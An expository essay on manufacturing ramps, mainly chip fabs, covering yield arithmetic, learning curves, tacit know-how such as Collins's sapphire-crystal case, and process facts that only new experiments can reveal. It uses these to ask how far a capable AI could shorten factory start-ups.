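# Manufacturing know-how an AI could absorb, and process facts only new experiments can supply

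## What a manufacturing ramp is and what has to be known to run one

A new factory often spends its first months or years making its product badly. It may lack knowledge that experts elsewhere already have, or knowledge that nobody has yet.

A manufacturing ramp is the period from the end of development until the factory runs at full volume. During the ramp, both output and the share of units that work are still climbing. Steel mills and drug plants have ramps too, but chipmaking is the running example here because chips take an unusually long chain of steps to make and people have studied their ramps for decades.

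### Process, recipe and yield

A process is the full sequence of physical steps, settings and materials that turns inputs into a product. In a chip factory, or "fab", the input is a blank wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines repeatedly lay films of material on it, print patterns on the films and etch parts of them away, until the wafer carries many copies of one circuit. Each copy is a die, which the manufacturer cuts out and packages to make a chip. A recipe is the list of settings for one step, which for etching includes the chamber pressure, electrical power, gas flows, temperature and time.

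A manufacturing process includes more than its recipes. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995), a study of five working chip plants, describes how engineers try to improve results. They adjust recipe settings such as dose and temperature, but they also switch material suppliers, change how technicians maintain a machine, replace fixtures, and occasionally redraw part of the circuit pattern. Any of these changes can disrupt another part of the process.

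Yield is the share of units started that come out working, and chipmakers split it in two. Line yield is the fraction of wafers that finish processing without breaking or suffering a gross error. Die yield is the fraction of dice on the finished wafers that pass the electrical test. Overall yield is the product of the two. If a fab starts 100 wafers with 500 dice on each and ruins ten wafers, line yield is 90 percent. The other 90 wafers carry 45,000 dice. If 27,000 of those work, die yield is 60 percent, and overall yield is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent of the 50,000 dice the fab set out to make.

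Die yield is the product of the yields at each step, because a die has to survive all of them. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.9 percent of the dice unharmed, about 61 percent work at the end (0.999 to the power 500). At 99 percent a step, fewer than one die in a hundred works. This calculation assumes that steps are independent and defects are evenly scattered. Real defects cluster on parts of a wafer, so it is not a reliable way to predict a particular fab's yield, but it shows why engineers try to eliminate losses of a tenth of a percent. These losses are hard to trace partly because the full electrical test comes at the very end, when a low die yield could come from one or more of several hundred steps.

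### How much there is to know about a chip process

The manufacturing process Bohn described in 1995 has several hundred steps on scores of automated machines. It has about 1,000 control variables, which staff can set, and a comparable number of environmental variables, which are surrounding conditions that also affect the result. The variables interact nonlinearly, so a setting that works well at one value of another variable may work badly at a different value. Two thousand variables form about two million pairs, too many for any factory to test, so engineers always depend on some prior idea of which few are likely to matter.

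Processes have grown longer since. ABC15's *Inside TSMC*, a television report from the Arizona plant of the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, puts the count at up to 4,000 steps. The reporter names no source, and any such count depends on what one calls a step, but a narrower figure makes it more plausible. *The Angstrom Era Explained* (2026), an announcement from the fab equipment maker Applied Materials, says that the newest type of transistor, known as gate-all-around, takes more than 500 steps by itself. (Its gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel through which the current flows.) That excludes the wiring above the transistors, which has more than 20 metal layers in leading AI chips. So the transistors now need roughly as many steps as a whole chip did in Bohn's day. With 4,000 steps, a survival rate of 99.9 percent per step would leave under 2 percent of the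 dice working, and a rate of 99.99 percent would leave 67 percent.

Chips are also a useful example because fabs test every die and so can measure yield exactly, but the companies keep the figures private. Bohn got wafer-by-wafer data from his five plants only on condition that he disguise the absolute yields, and he could say little about line yield except that plant averages ranged from below 80 percent to above 95 percent. Most current figures come from analysts, leaks, or what executives tell investors.

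### How far yields climb, and why they start low

*Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge* (Bohn, 1994) reports that semiconductor companies routinely raise the yields of their fabrication lines from below 40 percent to above 80 percent over several years, with very little new capital. By the 500-step arithmetic above, that means cutting the average loss at each step by a factor of four, from about 0.18 percent to about 0.045 percent. Bohn attributes the gains to many separate changes in procedures, control settings and materials. He also cites Chaparral Steel, a small American steelmaker that doubled the output of its original furnace and caster.

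Some products start with much lower yields. Bohn's 1995 study mentions one whose overall yield stayed close to zero for several months, and another whose overall yield rose fourteenfold in the two years after its first pre-prototype runs.

Recent ramps have much the same shape, as far as outsiders can tell. *Samsung'un 2 nm üretim sürecinde işler yolunda*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, relays a Korean report on Samsung's "2-nanometre" process (the name of a technology generation). Yield was about 20 percent in the second half of 2025 and has since reached 60 percent for chips ordered by two Chinese makers of Bitcoin-mining hardware. It was around 50 percent for Samsung's own phone processor on the same process. These numbers are third-hand, but they illustrate that yield on one process can vary by product.

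In January 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts that yields on the company's 18A process matched internal plans but were "still below what I want them to be" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Intel had said late in 2025 that 18A yields were improving by about 7 percent a month, according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026). The article is unclear about whether this means relative growth, which would double yield in a little over ten months, or percentage points, which would take yield from 40 to 80 percent in less than six. By July, the analyst firm BlueFin Research Partners considered the yield problems solved. Intel (2026) attributed second-quarter output above its own targets to better yields, shorter cycle times and more wafer starts across three processes, including 18A. A ramp has to improve all three, but a fab that starts more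 wafers before its yield is good mostly makes more scrap.

The slow start is puzzling because so much money is at stake. Most of a fab's costs are fixed and its output is proportional to wafers started times yield, so almost every extra working chip adds revenue at little extra cost, and chips sell for the most when they are new. In 1995 Bohn valued one percentage point of yield on a typical product at $250,000 to $2.5 million a year. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, by Bohn and Lapré, cites a later estimate of millions of dollars a month.

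In his 1994 article, Bohn argues that nobody made the changes on day one because knowledge of a process, and of how to run it, is incomplete at startup and grows gradually through several kinds of learning. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) describes knowledge of new processes as "riddled with holes", with dozens of new variables for engineers to identify, understand and control.

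Knowledge missing at one factory may be common at another, or a single technician on the night shift may have worked it out. TSMC's Arizona plant seems to be an example. Its president, Rose Castanares, told ABC15 that several hundred employees from Taiwan were there to install equipment and train local hires, and that it would take a couple of years before the local staff really understood what to do when things go wrong. TSMC could send people who already had the knowledge, but a company starting up a process that nobody has yet run at volume has no such colleagues to bring in. In both cases, yield would start low and rise slowly.

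### The learning curve

The standard way to chart that upward creep is the learning curve, which relates the cost of a unit, or the rate of defects, to the total number of units made so far. Researchers most often use a power law:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, C(1) is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) describes the curve as a straight line on logarithmic scales. People usually quote the steepness as a progress ratio, 2^(−b), which is the fraction of its earlier value that unit cost falls to when cumulative output doubles. At a ratio of 80 percent, b is about 0.32, and if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth about $51 and the thousandth about $11.

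Actual ratios ranged from 55 percent to 108 percent across more than a hundred studies that Lapré cites. A ratio above 100 means that cost rose with experience. After ten doublings, cost falls to a quarter of one percent of its starting value at a ratio of 55 percent, and more than doubles at 108 percent. Even within the single semiconductor company that Bohn and Lapré had data from, the cumulative production needed to raise yield by ten points ranged from fewer than 10 units to more than 200 (they disguised the units). The reasons they give include better systems for experimenting, knowledge carried over from other products, and more resources for experiments at some times than at others.

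The formula includes none of those reasons. Its only input is the amount produced, as if making things were enough to teach people how to make them, and Lapré complains that this turns learning into a "black box". There is good evidence that chipmaking doesn't work this way. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, and that production volume alone explained it poorly. In Lapré's summary of their results, cumulative engineering effort drove yields while a process was young, and volume began to matter only once the process had matured. The steel-wire maker Bekaert provides similar evidence. It ran one production line as a learning laboratory, and that line improved in step with the number of improvement projects its staff had completed. Staff on three other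 lines tried to copy it, but they struggled to learn from experiments and fell back on ordinary experience.

So effort matters as well as volume. But even a curve that counted engineering projects would leave out what the projects taught. Two fabs could both raise their die yield from 40 to 80 percent in the same three years. In the first, most of the gain might come from veterans of an older plant, who show the new technicians how to clean a chamber and which alarms to take seriously. In the second, engineers might find that a new film reacts with a residue from the previous step, which no one had ever had the chance to observe. The two curves could be identical. To tell the fabs apart, we would have to look at each problem they solved and check whether anyone, anywhere, already had the answer.

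This distinction affects forecasts of what a very capable AI could build, and how quickly. If ramps are slow mainly because a few experienced people hold the relevant skill, an AI that had absorbed that skill could apply it in every new factory from the first day, and much of the ramp might disappear. If the main reason is that the necessary facts are not yet known, the AI would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its advantage would be needing fewer of them. Writing about chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) separates the time it takes to produce a candidate, to establish that it is acceptable, and to make or observe the physical thing, and warns that speeding up the first may only leave the other two as the limits on progress. Wang therefore does not infer faster chip delivery from one vendor's claim of up to fiftyfold acceleration in a selected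 design task. According to Bohn and Lapré, an experimental batch that goes to the front of every queue in a fab still generally takes more than a month to return its result. At that pace, fewer than a dozen successive rounds of experiment fit into a year, so the forecast depends on how many rounds the ramp needs.

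## Know-how that people have but cannot write down

Unwritten know-how is knowledge that a person or team already uses successfully but has not put into words, or cannot. The veterans who show new technicians how to clean a chamber have it, even if their explanation of the method is wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that if he can ride a bike, he knows how to ride a bike, whether or not he knows how he does it.

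The condition needs evidence. Gourlay, in *Tacit knowledge*, a review of how researchers have used the term, retells the story of a lime-kiln operator who walked out of an interview because the kiln didn't "sound right". When pressed later, he could not, or would not, describe the sound. Gourlay notes that we never learn whether anything was wrong with the kiln. The operator's judgment is know-how the plant should want to keep, rather than a hunch, only if he is usually right.

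### More than we can tell

People usually call this sort of knowledge "tacit". The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a face we know among a million others but usually can't say how.

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this slogan doesn't make clear what kind of impossibility it means. Perhaps we can't tell what we know at this moment, but could with effort. Perhaps we could put any one piece of it into words, but never all of it at once. Or perhaps some of it can never be put into words. Most of the later arguments are about which of these is true, and for how much of what we know.

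Polanyi's other famous example shows why it is hard to decide. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and Polanyi gave the rule for the curve:

r ∝ v² / α

To balance at a given angle of lean, a cyclist must steer a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed calls for a curve four times as wide. This rule describes at least part of how to balance a bicycle, but nobody learns to cycle from it, because no rider can work it out and act on it in time. A robot with faster reactions might be able to. Whether this know-how counts as "unwritten" depends on whether the word means that no description exists or that people can't use the description.

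Polanyi also held that written knowledge, even a map, graph or formula, means nothing without a reader who brings some unspoken understanding to it, as Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. For example, a fab technician can follow the cleaning instruction "repeat until the particle count settles" only if they know what a settled count looks like.

### Five things that pass between people on a visit

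In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or did not, pass on through formulas, diagrams or written instructions. He listed five kinds. His examples came from laboratories, but each kind has a counterpart in industry.

Concealed knowledge is knowledge that people deliberately withhold or that a journal has no room to print. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, refused for many years to publish its principles because he feared Toyota would lose its advantage, according to *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on the business blog Commoncog.

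Mismatched salience occurs when an expert and a learner pay attention to different parts of a difficult procedure. An indefinite number of variables might matter, so the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask, even though nobody is hiding anything. Xerox had a similar problem when it first tried to collect its employees' knowledge. Kimble reports that Xerox recorded how the company thought people should do the work and ignored how they actually did it, which later proved vital.

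Ostensive knowledge is what one person can show another by pointing, demonstrating or letting them feel it, but cannot convey in words or photographs. If the kiln operator was right about the sound, it would be an example. He may not be able to describe it, but an apprentice standing next to him could learn to recognize it.

Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that a procedure depends on without the expert realising it. Collins's best-known case comes from his earlier study of teams building a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. One electrical lead had to be short to keep its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) low. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but got it right by accident when they copied working lasers. Factories have such habits too, and they are a separate problem because nobody there can say which ones to keep.

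Collins called the last kind uncognised or uncognisable knowledge. For example, people speak their native language grammatically without knowing how they do it. The nearest office example may be the skilled typist, who hits the right keys at speed but cannot label a blank keyboard. Gourlay points out that typists once learned the key positions consciously, so this is a mild case. Collins used two names because people disagree about the category. Some expect physics and brain science to explain every such ability one day, which would make the knowledge only uncognised. Others think abilities like language are uncognisable because they belong to societies, and no account of a single brain will capture them.

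Collins described how tacit knowledge of these kinds can become routine. Talking brings out what one side thought too obvious to mention. As science advances, people learn which of their habits mattered. A skill may also spread from person to person until a whole profession has it, still without a written account. And sometimes engineers build a "turnkey" machine that does the delicate part itself, so the next user doesn't need the skill.

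### The ringing sapphire

Collins developed the list to explain why scientists in the West took about twenty years to repeat a measurement made in Moscow. The physicists were working on detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. The detectors bounce laser light off heavy mirrors, and any vibration in the mirrors adds noise. The physicists wanted a mirror material that rings with a very pure tone, because its vibrations stay in a narrow band of frequencies, away from the signal.

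The quality factor, or Q, measures this. An object with a high Q rings for a long time after it is struck. Dividing Q by π gives the number of vibrations the object makes before its swing shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting size. The small sapphire crystals in this story vibrated around 40,000 times a second. At that rate, a crystal with a Q of 400 million takes about 53 minutes to fade that far, and one with a Q of 50 million takes less than seven.

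From about 1980, a team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but none got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999.

Lack of skill was only one possible reason. Crystals vary, and the Russian ones might have been special. The early work in Moscow was connected with guidance gyroscopes for cruise missiles, and the team did not correct the impression that its crystals were made for the military. Some Western scientists did not trust the result. But nearly all errors in this experiment make the reading too low, because energy can leak out of the crystal by many routes and hardly anything can accidentally feed energy in at exactly the right frequency. A very high reading is therefore hard to get by mistake, while a low one might only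 mean a poor set-up.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions with it over three weeks, but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

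The Glasgow group had never seen a high Q, but they kept trying because they had watched Checkhov correctly predict which changes would make a reading worse. Collins argues that this trust was itself part of what the visit passed on, since a team that doubts the result stops trying. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after a week of long days in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million, the first in the West. A crystal grown in America gave a similar figure, which showed that the sapphire did not have to be Russian. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

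Checkhov brought a way of hanging up a crystal and a way of spending one's time. The experimenter loops a single thread around the middle of the crystal, clamps the ends above it, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how the vibration decays. Energy escapes through friction between thread and crystal, inside the thread, at the clamp and in the remaining air. It also escapes if the hanging thread vibrates at nearly the same frequency as the crystal. Most of his tricks reduced one of these losses or made it quicker to look for them.

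The Glasgow group had been pumping the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that and accepted a vacuum ten or a hundred times worse, because he could learn nearly everything he needed at the higher pressure and save the best vacuum for the final measurement. He hung the crystal on as short a thread as possible. The resonances of a short thread lie further apart, so one is less likely to match the crystal's, and he wasted fewer set-ups. Glasgow had used long threads, like those that would eventually hold the mirrors in a full-scale detector. They had also used steel piano wire, and he gave them fine Chinese silk instead. Tungsten wire could improve the Q by a further factor of two, but it needed polishing to the right degree and was more sensitive to the clamping, so he left it until last.

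The thread also needs grease, because a thin film of fat between thread and crystal prevents friction. Checkhov showed the Glasgow team two ways to apply it. In one, he wiped lard onto a thicker Italian thread, hung the crystal in it to leave a faint greasy track, and then rehung the crystal with the fine silk sitting in that track. In the other, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist told Collins that he could judge the amount from experience by looking at the band of grease, though on the run Collins watched, the physicist thought there wasn't quite enough. The team also found by trial and error that some people's skin worked reliably, some only now and then, and some was too dry, so they began recording in their notebook whose grease was on which thread.

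Above all, they learned patience. They used to accept a reading as the true Q if it came out the same several times in a morning. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a reading.

The exploratory vacuum and the thread length could have been reported in a sentence or two, but researchers don't normally report the pressure of their practice runs, and a thread length looks like a choice made for some other reason. Collins classes both omissions as concealment or mismatched salience. Some of the other know-how was already in print. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film such as pork fat and described the clamping. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily have taken that for a schematic. The book did not convey how much these details mattered or how much care to take over them,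 and we have no exact language for degrees of care.

This single case isn't a clean test of what personal contact achieves. A mediocre crystal caused part of the failure after the first visits. The 1999 success took more effort as well as more teaching, and the published figure is "over" 100 million, short of Moscow's best. Contact also wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian results with tungsten wire. Still, the Stanford measurement is strong evidence that one person could carry the skill.

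As a remedy, Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a team takes 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first result, and later needs around seven runs for each new sample. A reader would then know that a month of failure means very little. Such a note takes only a few lines, but scientists leave it out by convention because it looks like weakness.

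### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Nearly a decade later, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins reclassified tacit knowledge into three kinds that differ in how hard they are to put into words. He has since said that his earlier writings mixed the three together.

Relational tacit knowledge is, in Collins's phrase, tacit "for no deep reason". It includes concealed knowledge, which people keep secret, and mismatched salience, where it doesn't occur to them that you need to know. It also includes cases where practitioners don't know what makes their work succeed. Given time, somebody can make any piece of it explicit, but people may never write down all of it, because there is always another detail and it is easier to let people talk to each other. The published papers on the TEA laser gave machining instructions for the electrodes and even manufacturers' part numbers, but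 Commoncog quotes Collins's finding that only scientists who had spent time with someone who had built a working laser managed to build one themselves.

Somatic tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of the limits of the human body. The bicycle formula is one example, and typing is another, since skilled typists slow down when they attend to the rules. A person can't follow the written rules fast enough, but a machine with quicker reactions might. Collins thinks somatic knowledge can in principle be explained, because he places the obstacle in our muscles and nerves, not mainly in the task.

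Collective tacit knowledge is located in a society, and individuals draw on it. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of the book, highlights Collins's image of the individual as a parasite on that shared knowledge. The standard example is again cycling, but in traffic. A rider has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the right way to do it differs between Amsterdam, Delhi and Beijing. Nobody can write it down once and for all, because each society keeps changing it. Collins thinks we cannot make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

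One job usually contains all three. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it cannot take over judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on what a community of eaters will tolerate.

A chip fab relies less on this kind of know-how than a bakery does, because an electrical test decides whether a die works and the test's limits are already numbers. But its staff also rely on unwritten agreements about when to stop a machine, when to wake an engineer and what a vague note from the last shift means. TSMC allows a couple of years for training its Arizona staff, which could reflect any of the three kinds of know-how.

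### The economists' answer

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. According to Kimble, they objected that economists had started to call any uncodified knowledge "tacit", as though nobody could have written it down.

They divided knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what they can't. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrated on the second. Whether a group writes down what it could depends, they argued, on the costs and benefits it sees. The costs include agreeing on a vocabulary and producing and updating a "codebook", an authorised dictionary that lets people decode the group's documents. Writing is worthwhile when a group needs to transfer knowledge, combine it with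 other knowledge, remember it or adapt it. If everyone agrees on what they are doing, the group may have no reason to write it down.

During a production ramp, a sensible manager might leave a good deal of know-how unwritten even though anybody could write it down, because keeping procedures current can take more time than they save. Suppose an engineer spends 80 hours writing and checking a procedure for cleaning a chamber, and each new technician who reads it saves ten hours of watching someone else. The procedure saves as much time as it took to write once eight technicians have read it. If the process is still changing and each month's changes take ten hours of rewriting, the line also has to take on a new technician every month to offset the upkeep.

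Cowan and his co-authors made a second argument, aimed at studies like Collins's. Sometimes a codebook exists, but the group's members know it so well that they never open it. An observer who sees no manual on the bench may conclude that the skill is tacit, even though everyone in the room learned it from a textbook years before.

The cost argument explains much of the sapphire case. Nobody mentioned the exploratory vacuum because writers cannot list every variable that might matter, and choosing which to list requires knowing what the reader lacks. That is a cost, though an odd one, because the writer can't tell where to direct the effort. The argument might even cover the grease, since a laboratory could weigh the lard and publish the milligrams per centimetre of thread. Perhaps nobody did because nobody had enough threads to grease to make it worthwhile, or because they didn't yet know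 whether the amount or the evenness of the film mattered. The second reason has nothing to do with codification, since finding out would take an experiment.

The argument is weaker on the part its proponents set aside, the knowledge that people cannot put into words. Cost can explain most unwritten knowledge only if that part is small, and setting it aside doesn't tell us its size.

### The replies

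In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002), the economists Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall objected that Cowan and his co-authors had failed to distinguish knowing facts about the world from having a skill. They also doubted that people can often write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. On this account, a written cleaning procedure is useful but not equivalent to the veteran's know-how.

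Codification also leads to a regress, because a codebook is itself a text that readers need some way to understand. Either the book explains itself, which is circular, or it relies on another book, which has the same problem. Kimble credits this objection to Paul Duguid, and Collins had drawn a similar lesson from Wittgenstein, that rules can't contain all the rules for applying them. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 "in the same way" will say 10, 12, 14. But "add a 2" would also permit 82, 822, 8222, and at a sports ground the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Collins thought we know which answer fits because we share a form of life. People learn from manuals all the time, but the regress shows that a manual works only for readers who already share enough background with its author.

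In his later scheme, Collins concedes much to the economists. If relational knowledge is tacit only because people keep it secret, overlook it or don't bother to spell it out, then cost-benefit reasoning can explain why it stays unwritten. But he thinks collective knowledge could not be written down whatever the budget.

Thornton raises a philosophical objection to Collins. Tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge, and Thornton thinks Collins loses sight of the second requirement. In the laser case, the builders copied a short lead without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton sees this as a feature of the copying process, not as knowledge that anyone had. He also finds it strange that Collins calls cycling "not quite so tacit" because a robot might do it by formula, since a robot's ability doesn't change what a human cyclist knows. He thinks Collins is describing tasks, and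 whether somebody can explain or mechanise them, when Collins claims to describe the way people know how to do them.

Thornton seems to be right about the laser, and the definition of unwritten know-how should reflect his point. The builders knew how to make a working laser, but they did not know that the lead had to be short, and it would be misleading to say they knew it in some hidden form. For someone planning a factory, though, the confusion Thornton complains of is rather useful. The planner wants to know whether anything other than the veteran can do the veteran's job, and a machine may do it by an entirely different method. For example, engineers can build an automated typing machine without finding out how typists know where the keys are.

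### What a patient learner could get past

Some know-how is unwritten because recording it takes too much work. A learner with unlimited patience, free to watch the experts for as long as it liked, would have an advantage over any human apprentice here, because the veteran wouldn't need to decide in advance what is worth saying. Watching also helps when know-how is unwritten because nobody noticed it, as in Glasgow, where the group needed to see the work done. Secret know-how is harder to learn if the learner isn't allowed to watch, though the Australian result suggests that a determined outsider can sometimes work it out by doing the experiments again.

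The outlook is different if acquiring the know-how requires belonging to a community. Collins wrote in New Scientist in 2010, as quoted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), that we only "borrow" collective knowledge and that only humans can know the unspoken conventions of traffic. The closest industrial evidence comes from Toyota. Most competitors failed to adopt its system even after Ohno published on it, and firms that hired its experts could not reproduce it, according to Commoncog. The knowledge may have belonged to the whole organisation. It is also possible that each expert knew one part and no rival hired enough of them, in which case enough observation would recover the knowledge.

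People pick up collective knowledge most easily, because they absorb it from birth, and expert detail with the most difficulty. For a machine, the order might be reversed. New employees at Toyota learn the company's ways quickly, so for humans, having to join a group first is at most a delay. Whether anything other than a human could pick up a group's ways is an open question. Collins says that he isn't making a prophecy, and that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. His standard example of an ability that might never be explained was forming acceptable sentences in one's native language. Language models have since learned to do this from text, although nobody has written down the rules. He could fairly reply that writing fluent sentences is still some way from knowing what driving or bread a community would accept.

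## Facts about a new process that nobody has yet

An undiscovered process fact is something about how a process behaves that we can't yet get from any person, record or feasible calculation. An example would be a reaction between a new film and the residue under it, if nobody had ever combined the two. The Moscow method of suspending a sapphire crystal was not undiscovered, because Checkhov already used it.

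### Three questions to ask before an experiment

If nobody already acts on a fact about a process, no record contains it, and nobody could feasibly calculate it from known physics, engineers can learn it only by running the process and measuring.

A fact counts as known if anyone in the world acts on it, even if they can't explain it. If a rival fab has solved the problem and kept the solution secret, the fact is already known, although a company without access to the rival may have to repeat the experiment, as the Australian group did with sapphire.

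Information in existing records counts as available even if nobody has drawn the conclusion from it. Suppose a log shows that defects rose on certain days, and a purchasing file shows that a supplier changed its solvent just before each increase. Anyone who read both files would immediately suspect the solvent. Proving that it caused the defects might still take a trial, because the files only show that the two things happened together.

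Whether a calculation is feasible depends on the date and the budget. Better software can make it possible to calculate a fact that once required an experiment. Even when a calculation is feasible, engineers may sensibly run an experiment instead, for example if a furnace trial takes an hour and the simulation takes a week. In a chip fab, simulation is usually faster, because even an express batch takes more than a month.

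### Two measurements and many curves

Suppose an engineer etches trenches at two marks on a temperature dial. The trench is 100 nanometres deep at setting 1 and 200 at setting 2, and she wants to know how deep it will be at setting 4. The obvious guess is 400, from the straight line y = 100x. But her two measurements also fit

y = 100x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

for every value of c, because the extra term is zero at both settings. At setting 4 it equals c × 3 × 2, so the predicted depth is 400 + 6c. If c is 10, the trench will be 460 nanometres deep, and if c is −10, it will be 340.

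She can use physics to narrow c. If a hotter wafer never etches more slowly, the curve can't slope downward anywhere between settings 1 and 4. Its slope is 100 + c(2x − 3), so c must lie between −20 and 100, and the depth at setting 4 must lie between 280 and 1,000. If she also knows that the surface already reacts about as fast as fresh gas arrives, extra heat brings diminishing returns, so c can't be above zero and the range shrinks to between 280 and 400. Neither step uses another wafer, but the second is valid only if she is right about the gas.

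If the dial controlled etching time, she could work out the answer without another experiment. Etching for no time removes nothing, and the formula gives a depth of 2c at zero, so c would have to be zero and the answer would be 400. (This assumes that the etch starts at once and doesn't first have to break through a surface layer.) With a temperature dial, there is no setting where she knows the depth without measuring it, so she has to run the process.

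A run at setting 4 would determine c if noise is small. A run at setting 3, where the formula gives 300 + 2c, is less useful because a 5-nanometre error there becomes a 15-nanometre error in the prediction for setting 4. The true curve might also have another bend, from a term d(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). A run at setting 3 can't detect this term because it is zero there, but it adds 6d at setting 4.

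Not knowing c matters much less between the measured points. At setting 1.5 the formula gives 150 − c/4, so if c could be anywhere from −20 to 100, the depth would be between 125 and 155 nanometres. That range is 30 nanometres wide, compared with 720 at setting 4. Predicting between measured points is called interpolation, and predicting beyond them is called extrapolation.

A more intelligent engineer could not work out c from the two measurements either, because they don't determine it. She might know more about similar etches and start with a narrower range for c, which would help a lot, but that knowledge is information beyond the two measurements.

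### What perfect reasoning leaves over

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, give a general version of this argument. They split the smallest average error that any method of prediction could achieve into two parts:

R(Y | X, Zⁿ) = R(Y | X, W) + MER

Here Y is the result to predict, X is the settings for the new run, Zⁿ is the n results already on record, and W is the true constants of the process. R is the lowest error achievable with the information after the bar. The first term on the right is process noise, the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the process. The second, the minimum excess risk, is the added error from not knowing W.

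In the etching example, suppose the engineer thinks every value of c between −20 and 0 is equally likely, and repeated runs at one setting have a standard deviation of 10 nanometres. Noise contributes 10², or 100, to her expected squared error, and uncertainty about c contributes 6² × 20²/12, or 1,200. The total is 1,300, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 36 nanometres, compared with 10 if she knew c.

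A real engineer or program may do worse than 1,300 by misreading the data or forgetting some physics. Better reasoning can remove that extra error, but it can't bring the error below 1,300. Xu and Raginsky prove that nobody can make better predictions from something derived from the records than from the records themselves, so summarising or re-analysing the records cannot lower this minimum.

One new run at setting 4 would cut the 1,200 to about 100, and repeating that run would cut the figure further. But a thousand more runs at settings 1 and 2 would leave it at 1,200, because the c term is zero there.

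Xu and Raginsky also give general upper bounds on the floor, which shrink with d/n or its square root, depending on how one scores errors. Here d is the number of unknown constants and n is the number of past runs. A process with twice as many unknown constants needs about twice as much data to reach the same bound. The bounds assume that past runs and the new one come from the same process, with settings chosen in the same way. A company starting a new process often has plenty of data from the old one, which doesn't meet this assumption.

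They make two other assumptions that matter in a factory. The first is that computing costs nothing, so their ideal reasoner works out every consequence of known physics. Real engineers pay for calculation, so the test has to account for feasible cost. The second is that the true process is among the models the reasoner considers.

### Values, interactions and variables nobody has listed

The curve example has an unknown value. The engineer knows that temperature affects depth and wants a number.

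An unknown interaction between two settings is harder to find. Suppose a baseline recipe gives a depth of 100, raising the pressure alone gives 110, and raising the gas flow alone gives 115. Raising both gives 125 if the effects add up, and 125 + b if they interact. The first three runs are consistent with any b, so engineers who change one setting at a time from the same baseline will never find it.

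Interactions between steps are especially awkward because different people often run the steps. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews defects in photoresist, the light-sensitive film that carries a pattern onto the wafer. The newest lithography machines keep only a very shallow layer in focus, so the film has to be very thin. A thin film captures less light, which roughens the pattern, and it withstands the following etch less well. A decision about focus can therefore cause a defect several steps later.

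The Saturn V's main engine took roughly 3,200 full-scale tests to develop, according to the blogger chaotropy in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*. About 2,000 of them were part of a programme to stop a destructive interaction between the flame and the acoustics of the chamber. Engineers judged each new layout of the injector plate by firing it. With today's computers, they might have ruled out some of the layouts before firing them.

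The worst case is a variable that nobody has listed. Electrical discharge machining, which cuts metal with sparks, had this problem. Stray voltage reacted with contaminants in the fluid around the workpiece and corroded its surface. Bohn reports that this continued until the early 1990s, when manufacturers developed power supplies that reduced it. Before anyone traced the damage to stray voltage, an engineer could have tuned every setting on the machine without finding the cause.

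An engineer can't plan an experiment on a variable she has never thought of. Factories often use screening experiments, which vary many candidate variables to find the few that matter. *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge* notes that these experiments are possible only for variables that staff can already control. The article also cites research on how the makers of new machines learn of new variables once customers start using the machines.

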